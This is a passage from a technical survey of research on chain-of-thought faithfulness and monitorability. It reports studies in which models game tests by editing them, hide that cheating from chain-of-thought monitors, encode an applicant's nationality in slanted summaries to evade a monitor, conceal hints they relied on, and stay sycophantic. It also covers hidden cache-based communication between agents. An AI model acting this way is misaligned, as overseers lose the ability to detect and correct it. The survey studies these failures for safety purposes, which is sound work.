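An overseer needs to know whether the model corrects errors openly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists silent error correction as one way a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model makes a mistake in its text, then fixes it internally without mentioning the fix. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each reasoning step against a supplied text, found that 49.5 percent of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of these chains the model fell back on memorized knowledge, while in others it recognized the problem and corrected it openly in a later step.

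None of the three training methods rewards the model for openly correcting a faulty step. CSR takes the answer immediately after the broken chain, so the model can't write a correction. LIFT lets the model continue, but it discards chains that score below 0.5 because in these the model typically ignores or corrects the replaced step. A training objective could instead accept an unchanged answer whenever the text explains why the faulty step doesn't matter.

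Editing the reasoning is also a poor way to detect what it leaves out. As in Jia and colleagues' test with edited guesses, a model that merely copies its answer from the end of the reasoning will pass, even if the reasoning never mentions the professor.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Removing the professor's remark from the prompt is a direct way to find out whether it mattered. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this into a training signal. Their method works in five steps:

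1. Make a pair of questions. In the cue-based version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the changed question omits it. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by turning "most" into "least".
2. Run the model on both questions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the original question, chain and answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to the changed question. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
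4. Have an untrained copy of the first model rewrite each unfaithful chain, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. For cues, the instructions are to say outright that the cue influenced the answer.
5. Train the model towards the faithful chains and away from the unfaithful ones, and repeat.

The loss for a pair of chains is

−R · ln p(faithful chain and its answer) − 0.4 · R · ln(1 − p(unfaithful chain and its answer))

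The weight R is 5 when reading the chain changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In most cases where the chain helps the simulator, the model followed a cue, so a larger weight can also teach the model to follow cues more often. With R at 5, the larger models followed cues about as often as before.

Hase and Potts trained models with up to 235 billion parameters. Their main measure for cues is the G-mean, the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that never reports an influence scores zero, however rare influence is. The 35-point gain in "monitor accuracy" that they highlight is the increase in G-mean for gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The gain was 31 to 48 points on four other datasets.

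| Model and test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |
| Qwen3-4B, unseen cues | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B, unseen cues | 35 | 70 |
| gpt-oss-20b trained on MMLU, tested on ARC | 55 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b trained on MMLU, tested on MedQA | 25 | 72 |

In one example, training made gpt-oss-120b's sycophancy visible to a reader without reducing it. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model played down the offence and answered no. After training, it called the act inconsiderate in its reasoning, wrote that it would adjust its response to align with the user's view, and again answered no.

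Asking the model to be honest helped much less than training it. The best of four prompts, which described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B, raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

Rewriting was also about five times as fast as reinforcement learning on the same reward, reaching a G-mean of 78 in two hours rather than more than ten. On unseen cues, rewriting reached 81, while reinforcement learning levelled off around 67. Chains stayed about the same length with rewriting but grew from 137 to 187 words with reinforcement learning. The advantage depends on knowing what to write. Nearly every rewrite succeeded for cues, but only 70 to 80 percent did for generic questions, so Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 samples per question for the generic ones.

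The gains on generic questions were small, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, and some of that did not come from the chains. On ethics questions about everyday conduct and on law questions, a simulator that saw only the answers also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to guess. The chain's contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on a logical entailment task and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. There was no gain on MMLU.

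Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They put the cue in the changed question, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond. The model could only guess which cue to discuss, and a chain of thought of reasonable length cannot cover every way someone might alter a question.

Training failed more clearly with cues against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. The model fitted the training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new questions. Hase and Potts connect this with language models' known trouble with negation. Every question had only two options, so a cue against one was logically a cue for the other. The skill still did not carry over, which suggests that the model learned to report particular kinds of cue more than whatever had influenced its answer.

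### What an outside simulator fixes and adds

A private code earns no reward here, unlike with the predictability score, because the simulator is an outside reader. Answer copying earns no reward either, because the simulator already has the original answer and must predict a different one. Reading "the answer is B" doesn't help it work out that the model would have chosen D without the professor's remark. Of the objectives covered so far, this one best distinguishes disclosing a hint from copying an answer.

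The simulator can also make errors. It may misread a sound explanation, causing the program to treat the chain as unfaithful. It may also predict correctly by luck, which repeated attempts make more likely. If an uninformative rewrite had a 20 percent chance of leading the simulator to the right option, and the attempts were independent, 89 percent of such chains would pass within ten tries.

Persuasive writing is less of a danger here than with a judge who rates explanations, because the program compares each prediction with what the model did. If the model denies the professor's influence in its chain, it will mislead the simulator and lose the reward. But the program checks only the predicted answer, so the simulator would be just as accurate if the model admitted following the professor but invented a respectable motive.

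Someone also has to think of the cue before the method can be used. A developer who already suspects that the professor's remark affects the answer can check by deleting it and running the model again, without reading any reasoning. The results on unseen cues and new datasets therefore matter most. But all the unseen cues were explicit suggestions about the answer, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and generic questions.

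### Self-consistency as a training goal

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train for such relations between answers in general. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so the scores don't reflect whether a model gives one answer to a user who favours B and another to a user who favours D. They propose a function φ that is 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it is not, and add λ times its expected value to the usual training objective. Different versions of φ would penalise sycophancy, contradictory factual claims and unfaithful reasoning.

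Their main argument is that it is easier to check whether two responses are consistent than to write a correct one. Language models could therefore do much of the checking, often without a known right answer.

For chains of thought, Pres and colleagues would change the factors described as decisive in the chain and check that the answer responds as the chain implies. If the chain attributes the answer to algebra but the model relied only on a professor's remark that the chain doesn't mention, changing the numbers will reveal the mismatch. If the model relied on both, the answer may still respond to the numbers, and the test will miss the remark's influence. Hase and Potts choose their edits without consulting the chain, so they avoid this gap for the cues they include.

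A model can also match its behaviour to its descriptions of itself by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues accept that such degenerate solutions call for a separate reward for helpfulness, and they cite work in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. They also warn that people who judge consistency from explanations are easily swayed by plausible ones, and that strong pressure to be consistent may lead a model to represent itself as a single system under training and evaluation. Such a model could anticipate oversight. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report a deceptive intention, but this assumes that training rewarded accuracy in the cases where deception would be advantageous.

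### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings another

Each of these methods trains on one test but is meant to produce a broader change. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the gains spread. Contextual tests change the text of the reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, cutting it short, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. The parametric test instead changes the weights so that the model unlearns the knowledge in one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes.

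For each question, they sampled several chains, scored them on one test, and trained the model on either the best chain or the contrast between the best and the worst. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, then evaluated the trained models on all the tests.

Training on a contextual test improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83 percent), and training on the parametric test improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85 percent). Sun and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric and recommend the parametric test as the more reliable target. These success rates are almost the same, though, and the second omits a configuration they excluded from the analysis. The benefit of contextual training depends heavily on which test is used, which supports their view better. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, training on filler gave 83 percent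 of the parametric gain from direct training, while training on inserted mistakes gave only about a fifth.

Training on inserted mistakes is the closest of these to CSR and LIFT, but in 8 of 12 cases it made answers less stable when the chain was reworded without changing its meaning. Akter and colleagues found that CSR instead raised stability under rewording by 16 to 20 points. Their verifier may explain the difference, since it limits the penalty to edits that break the argument, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

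Sun and colleagues left hints out of their tests because the results of hint tests depend heavily on how one judges whether a chain has acknowledged a hint. The parametric test cannot replace hint tests, because it can only remove knowledge that the chain states. Their results therefore do not show whether a model that scores better on either kind of test is more likely to mention the professor.

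## Decisions taken from messages, tool results and written descriptions

An AI agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, often acts on text other than its own chain of thought. It may run a program it has written, call a tool, read another model's message or work from a description of an image, and an overseer can read all of these. The readable pathway is often easier to compute in these cases than for a chain of thought, because a separate program or model call can take the next step.

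| Readable text | Output that follows from it alone | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The program's result | Run it in an interpreter |
| Tool result | The answer the result supports | Ask for an answer with the original input removed |
| Message | The decision the message supports | Give a model the message and nothing else |
| Image description | The answer the description supports | Give a model the question and the description, without the image |

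### Running a program that the model wrote

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to translate each question into code with English comments. A solver, such as a Python interpreter or a planning program, then ran the code to get the answer. In one example, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The model writes down the two relations, and the solver applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. The solver never receives the question itself, so information about the question reaches it only through the code.

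With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems was 72.3 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for an ordinary chain of thought. On family relations it was 58.9 percent, compared with 48.5. On the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA it was only 63.0 percent, compared with 72.5, partly because Codex made syntax errors in a logic language that was rare in its training data.

When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and let the model state the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K but rose by 2.9 points on a robot-planning task. Each action in a robot's plan already corresponds to a line of the chain, so the solver has little left to compute. Likewise, a program can compute 120 − 12 or just print 108. Running either one gives perfect agreement, so a model can copy an answer as easily in code as in prose.

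The solver also ignores the comments, which are the part people without programming experience can read. In the main experiments, nothing forced the code to match the comments. Human raters judged only 66.7 percent of the StrategyQA chains with correct answers to be fully correct. One chain reached the right answer about Karachi and Alexander the Great from the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

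Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to code remains opaque. If a professor's remark leads the model to write a line that sets the answer to B, the solver will return B, and the program may never mention the professor. *Logic-LM* (2023), which also uses a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. However, the answer follows from the program whether or not the formulation is correct, and a correct formulation makes the answer right. Translation errors are still a concern in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), which relaxes the logical constraints when the exact program fails to give a unique answer.

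### Tool results that leave the answer unchanged

A model that calls a tool usually still has the original input, so it can ignore what the tool returns. *CodeV* (2025) describes visual agents that crop the wrong part of an image and still answer correctly. Someone reading the transcript would assume the crop supplied the evidence.

*ToolGate* (2026) measures how tool calls change an agent's answer by forcing it to answer immediately before and after each call. With Qwen3-VL-30B, calls corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled right ones. When the tool's output was wrong and the earlier answer was right, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases. Most calls left the answer unchanged, so a transcript full of tool calls is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. A call that didn't change the answer may still have been useful, because its result could have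 made the model more confident or mattered later.

Rewarding tool use only when the final answer is correct can make the problem worse. In *FaithEyes* (2026), the average number of tool calls fell towards zero under this reward, because good tool use went unrewarded on questions the model couldn't answer. Scoring the calls separately from the answer prevented this. Separate scoring keeps useful-looking calls in the transcript, but does not by itself make the answer depend on them.

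### A summary that conveys what it leaves out

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the decision depends only on the readable text. In the first step, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a loan application and summarizes the relevant factors. In the second, the same model reads only the summary and answers "accept" or "reject". A frozen copy of the model checks the summary for references to nationality and rates them from 0 to 10, and the training program deducts a tenth of the rating from the reward.

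The researchers generated the applications so that using nationality would increase the reward. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then flipped 30 percent of the labels at random. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Income and expenses therefore predict the label 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A decision earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so the best average reward is 1 with nationality and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without it.

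Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the reward above 0.4, while the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct label the same. The reward dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting the decisions even though the step that made them never had access to the application.

The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but when she was English it described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income and needing careful consideration. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the work, Farquhar said that the difference is hard to spot without placing the two summaries side by side.

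An agreement term could not have caught this because the full model and the readable pathway are identical, as in Markovian training. The writer passes on a verdict through its choice of words, as in the degeneration of text classifiers.

The monitor's penalty discourages the model from mentioning nationality. If the two rewards count equally, using nationality can add as much as 0.6, while an explicit mention would get a rating of about 7 and subtract 0.7. But in one experiment Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still left it out and encoded it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped which summaries it tried during training. The reward for correct decisions was then enough to teach it the code.

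Their remedy, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes which step gets credit for which reward:

- In ordinary training, the summary step learns from the monitor's rating and the reward for the later decision.
- In MONA, the summary step learns only from the monitor's rating, and the decision step learns only from the decision reward.

With MONA, the reward reached roughly 0.4, and swapping the nationality made almost no difference. The monitor and the rewards were the same as before, so the improvement came from withholding the decision reward from the summary writer.

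The drawback is that the writer no longer learns which facts help the decision. That did little harm here, since income and expenses are obvious facts to include. On a harder task, an overseer would have to reward summaries that look useful, which is the "non-myopic approval" in the name. Markovian training depends on the signal that MONA removes, because the model learns what to write by being rewarded for correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance and don't recommend it for current systems.

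They also tried scoring each summary by the decision a frozen model made from it. The writer learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions also depended on nationality. A frozen model can't learn a private code, but it can still respond to a favourable or unfavourable tone.

Comparing the trained decision step with a frozen one gave a less clear result, because a trained reader can outperform an untrained one even when the text contains no code. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model earned nearly as much from the summaries as the trained one. By the end, the trained model's advantage had risen to about half of its reward, which suggests that the two steps had developed a code that worked best between them. But the advantage was also about half under MONA, where the summaries were neutral and the decision step had simply become better at judging them.

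### Answering without the image

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, and it can answer a question about an image without describing what it used. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, reward the model for descriptions that are good enough to replace the image. Each training example involves two passes:

1. The model receives the image and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It earns a reward if the answer is correct.
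2. The same model receives the question and the description without the image, and answers again. The description earns a reward if this second answer is correct.

The training program standardizes the two rewards separately and gives them equal weight. In one timing test, the second pass lengthened training by 24 percent, from about 10.5 to 13 hours.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The middle column is for models trained on the same data but rewarded only for the answer.

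| Model | Untrained | Answer reward | Answer and description rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from the answer reward. The description reward added less than two points.

Li and colleagues measured how often models bypass their descriptions by counting the questions that a model answered correctly but that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer correctly from that model's description. The description reward lowered this rate on five of seven benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered the rate on three benchmarks, raised it on three and left one unchanged. The paper reports averages of 9.8 percent with the reward and 10.1 percent without it, but the mean of the seven published rates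 is 8.7 percent in both cases. On this evidence, the reward made the larger model slightly more accurate without making it rely more on what it had written.

The design gives a model several ways to earn the reward with a poor description. The question stays visible in the second pass, so the model may guess the answer from general knowledge. The description can also state the answer, and since the same model writes and reads it during training, the model could develop a private code. The second answer only has to be correct, so nothing penalizes a mismatch with the model's first answer.

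Other methods close some of these gaps. *CapRL* (2025) has a separate text-only model answer multiple-choice questions from the caption, and filters out questions that don't require the image. *SafeCap* (2026) also uses a frozen text-only model as its reader. *Seeing with You* (2026) identifies stated answers as a key failure and adds a language model that checks for them:

caption reward = (1 − leak) · (solver's expected accuracy)

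Leak is 1 if the checker finds the answer in the caption and 0 otherwise. The solver also receives the image, so its accuracy does not depend on the caption alone. Such a checker would catch "the answer is B" more easily than a slanted description, which could steer the solver as the loan summaries steered the decision.

### Rewarding answers that a reference model finds likely

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) addresses mismatches between reasoning and answers in models that watch a first-person video of someone doing an everyday task and choose the next action. Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy, but a GPT-4.1 judge found that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9 percent of cases. In one example, the reasoning suggests moving a ball to the golf tee, but the model's answer is to hit the ball with the club.

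The remedy uses a reference model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the trained model's. For each correct response, the training program averages the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the video, the question and the reasoning. It caps this average at 0.95. The response gets a bonus of 0.5 unless its capped average is more than 0.01 below the mean for the group of responses to the same question. The method also drops the usual KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

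Chen and colleagues compared this with several variants. All figures are percentages, and "new tasks" refers to videos of unfamiliar activities in unfamiliar places.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar setting | Accuracy, new tasks | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.3 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| No KL penalty | 55.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to probability | 56.6 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
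| Reference model answers again | 55.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Dropping the KL penalty accounts for about half of the gain in consistency. In the most consistent variant, the reference model writes a new answer, and the original response earns a bonus if that answer is correct. This variant was less accurate, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise from sampling the new answers.

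The reference model still receives the video as input, so its prediction doesn't depend on readable text alone. Like the predictability score of Anwar and colleagues, the bonus doesn't distinguish between chains that make the answer equally likely, and a chain can earn it by stating the answer. The cap doesn't prevent this. The judge's rating is a somewhat better guide, but a convincing after-the-fact justification would also be rated highly.

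### Messages that no one can read

Agents can also exchange internal states instead of text. As a transformer reads, it stores numbers for each token at every layer, and its attention uses these numbers, called the KV cache, when it writes. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one agent's cache to the next agent's, so the second agent can continue without a written message. Copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation.

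The performance benefit is disputed. *KVMARK* (2026) describes consistent accuracy gains over text on mathematics, commonsense and coding tasks. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such channels matched text but never beat it, and an audit that found overall accuracy does not show how much the hidden message contributed. It also notes that deployed multi-agent systems still communicate in text.

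*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) writes the receiving agent's output as p(y | X, C), where X is the receiver's own input and C is the transferred cache. If C were a text, an overseer could read it, edit a sentence or give it to a different model. With a cache, the only readable input left is X. An agreement term would then have to be

KL( p(y | X, C), p(y | X) )

Reducing this to zero would train the receiver to ignore the other agent, which defeats the purpose of communicating.

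A partial substitute would be to translate the cache into text. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains messages so that a model can reconstruct text from them, with the aim of making them more useful to the receiver. A designer could give the receiver this reconstructed text instead of the cache and penalize any difference in its output. If the outputs matched, the text would be enough to produce the same answers on the cases tested, but the cache could still contain information that matters in other cases.

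In the loan experiment, slanted wording would have been unnecessary if the first step had passed on its cache instead of a summary. That cache is computed from the full application, so it could carry the applicant's nationality directly, and the monitor would have no summary to rate. Swapping the nationality and rerunning the system would still reveal its influence, since that test needs only inputs and decisions. But the overseer would first have to suspect nationality, without a message to read for clues.

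Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to disclose whether their agents communicate through internal states, store shared memories as internal states or receive parts of each other's KV caches. It also recommends reporting opaque serial depth, but warns that sharing caches could increase this depth only slightly while still allowing worrying hidden communication.

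## When training pressure reaches the reasoning text

Many safety researchers advise developers not to train on what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping it. Yet several methods for improving agreement do apply training pressure to this text. Anwar and colleagues reward some chains over others, and Hase and Potts train models towards rewritten chains. Most of the evidence behind the advice concerns rewards that punish particular content, which an agreement term alone does not do.

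### Training against a monitor

The advice rests largely on *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which first measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor catch cheating. During a training run at OpenAI, a frontier model found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work: exiting the program early and raising an exception that skipped the tests. GPT-4o, as the monitor, caught 95 percent of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought and 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

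The researchers then trained a weaker agent to repair small codebases with failing tests. The agent could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's changes to the tests. When the agent was rewarded only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more often. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the agent's chain of thought caught nearly every case.

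A second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its chain. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less overall than the first agent, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating. In a typical chain, the agent considers a few fixes and which functions to look at, then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

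A developer can also use the monitor without training on it, by drawing new solutions until the monitor accepts one. Baker and colleagues tried this with both agents, allowing up to 32 attempts. Early in training, the second agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, the second agent's rate of accepted cheats began to climb quickly, while the first agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the first agent's attempts, so a developer would at least know that something was wrong.

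Stopping training early would keep the benefit and avoid the harm, but a developer can know when to stop only by counting actual cheats. Baker and colleagues could do this because they built the tasks around a cheat that a program can detect. On most tasks, a developer would see the monitor flag less cheating but could not tell whether the model had stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend not putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought and accepting some loss of performance, which they call a monitorability tax.

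Concealment was easy in this experiment because the monitor could not see the agent's actions and editing a test takes little reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheats to be harder to carry out without writing about them, but they expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve.

### Penalizing only the output

The obvious alternative is to punish bad outputs and leave the chain alone. Drori and colleagues found that this can change the chain anyway, in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). In reinforcement learning, one reward for the whole response multiplies two gradients:

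update = average of [ reward × ∇ ln p(chain | prompt) + reward × ∇ ln p(output | prompt, chain) ]

A penalty on the output is part of the reward, so it affects how the model is trained to write its reasoning as well as its output. If the reasoning never mentions the forbidden topic, the output is less likely to mention it, so training makes such reasoning more common. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover. Parametric feedback spillover works through the weights. The same network writes both texts, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also start to make its reasoning look safe.

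Each problem has a proposed remedy. Reward targeting removes the output penalty from the first product, so the penalty no longer favours particular chains. "Mind and face" has one model write the chain and another write the output, so the two share no weights.

In each of three settings, the researchers penalized something in the output and measured whether it also disappeared from the chain of thought. They averaged the results over ten runs.

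| Setting | What the penalty targeted | Effect on the chain | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B submits an answer to a script that contains the solution | Mentioning the script or reading its code | Fewer mentions, though the model still got nearly every answer right | Effect gone, reward still high |
| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing the derivative in expanded form | Expanded form vanished | Most of it returned, same reward |
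| Qwen3-4B answers questions with a hint, such as a professor's remark | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, reward near zero |

The abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning a gain in at least one with no loss in the other. That holds for the first two settings. In the third, each remedy used alone also kept the hint visible in the chain, but reduced the reward. This setting is the closest to the question of disclosure, and the model could earn the reward only by using the hint, because the correct answers were random.

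The polynomial task isn't a case of concealment. The model could factor a derivative with the product rule, without needing the expanded form, so its chain of thought may have changed because it switched methods. Drori and colleagues accept this reading. In the other two settings, the model could not reliably succeed without doing what it had stopped mentioning.

These results matter for agreement terms that act only on the answer. Blocking the gradient to a finished chain does not shield the reasoning text from training, because the update still changes the weights that generate the next chain. This effect can also be desirable. Jia and colleagues never rewarded disclosure, but some of their changes to the update still led models to write out their cheats in code repair tasks.

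### Pressure by accident

Developers have also put pressure on reasoning unintentionally. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. They cite it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes there. The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures therefore do not describe Argon's own training.

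Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the features track the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cheats rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80, or by a tenth. Much of the 61 percent drop may therefore reflect chains that still disclosed the cheat but used fewer telltale words. A monitor that searches for keywords would have lost more of its ability to detect cheats than a careful reader would.

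Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Without that comparison, a decline in these mentions could not be attributed to the penalty, because Anwar and colleagues saw chains of thought stop revealing cheating under a task reward alone.

The known cases at Anthropic involve production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward function had access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chain of thought was also exposed to the training signal, apparently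 because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. A comment under the post quotes what appears to be a statement from Anthropic that one of the errors affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

A reward function that can read the chain may give it little weight, and Redwood offers no before-and-after measurement like Google's. Redwood guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain than OpenAI's models do, but it doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. It suspects that Claude models don't sharply separate thinking from output, so pressure on the output also affects the thinking. That would be the parametric spillover Drori and colleagues describe, but occurring in much larger models.

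Redwood also notes that Anthropic does not rely much on readable chains in its risk reports and so had not made protecting them a top priority. Redwood worries more about later models, because developers may use these models' chains to start training them, and they could inherit the concealment.

Redwood says that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. The chance that an error in 8 percent of samples appears in none of 100 random samples is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For an error in 0.01 percent of samples, the same audit would succeed only about 1 percent of the time, so Redwood also suggests an automatic test that alters the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode unchanged and checks whether the reward changes.

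This test would always flag an agreement term that rewards the reasoning text, because the term's value is supposed to depend on that text. A developer who uses such a term would have to run the test separately on every other part of the reward.

### Which rewards make models hide their reasoning

Pressure on the chain does not always produce concealment, and the published experiments had seemed inconsistent. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the outcome before training. They split the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a chain reward, which depends only on the text of the chain. The output reward determines what the model has to compute, and the chain reward determines what it can write. The pair falls into one of three classes:

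- The rewards are in conflict if text that earns a high chain reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. Baker and colleagues' second agent faced such a pair, since editing the tests paid off and writing about it did not.
- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still announce, in capitals, that it is going to cheat.
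- They are aligned if text that earns a high chain reward leads the model to compute something that also earns more output reward. Rewarding sound steps in a derivation is an example.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the classification on two tasks, using ordinary reinforcement learning and a variant in which the model learns from feedback in its context. In the first task, the model tracked the state of a coin through a series of flips. A length penalty conflicted with this task because it forced the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. In the second, the model planted a backdoor in a program while a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. On both tasks, monitorability collapsed under the rewards they had classified as conflicting and stayed high under the others.

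Models also had more trouble learning from conflicting rewards than from the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong default tendency to reason openly, and it may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though the reward favoured it.

The researchers tested the framework only modestly, on two tasks they designed themselves. It also assumes that the chain of thought starts out transparent and that the model needs it to do the task. Applying the framework takes knowledge that developers often lack. For example, a developer who believes that an agent can pass the tests only through honest repairs would classify a penalty on talk of cheating as harmless. That classification becomes wrong once the agent discovers that it can edit the tests, and nothing in the reward itself shows the change.

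### The professor's hint with and without a penalty

An agreement term depends on both the chain and the output, so it does not fit neatly into either kind of reward. We can still ask whether a truthful chain earns the best total. In the exam example, the full model gives option B a probability of 0.9 because of the professor's remark, while a reader who sees only the chain gives it 0.2. Suppose the professor is right 80 percent of the time, and let λ be 1. The average task loss is 0.54 nats if the model uses the hint and 1.33 nats if it does not.

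The last column adds a monitor that charges 1 nat whenever the chain admits to following the professor.

| What the model does | Task loss | Agreement term | Total, disclosure free | Total, disclosure punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint while the chain argues for D | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Stops using the hint | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Follows the hint and discloses it | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
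| Follows the hint and just states "the answer is B" | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When disclosure carries no penalty, a truthful chain of thought earns the highest possible total reward, so the agreement term is not in conflict with the task. But a chain that just copies the answer earns the same total, so the term is closer to orthogonal than to aligned.

When the monitor penalizes disclosure, the truthful chain has the second-highest total penalty and copying clearly has the lowest. Even a very small penalty on disclosure would break the tie. The agreement term now makes matters worse for the overseer. Before training, the chain supported D and the answer was B, a mismatch anyone could notice. After training, the chain and the answer match, but they would also match if the chain used invented algebra to support B.

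The result changes if the training program can rule out copying and invented arguments, as Hase and Potts's simulator test largely does. With the last row gone, staying silent about the hint no longer helps the model, so its easiest way to avoid the punishment is to stop using the hint. The penalty then deters the conduct, as its designer intended.

This depends on the sizes of the terms. The penalty for disclosure has to exceed 0.79 nats. Otherwise, the model will disclose the hint and keep using it, which still leaves the overseer informed. λ also has to exceed about 0.69. At λ = 0.5, the total penalty for following the hint silently is 1.12, less than the penalty for giving it up, so the model conceals the hint again. Developers would not know these values in a real training run, so they could not easily tell which side of the threshold the run is on.

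### The argument for an exception

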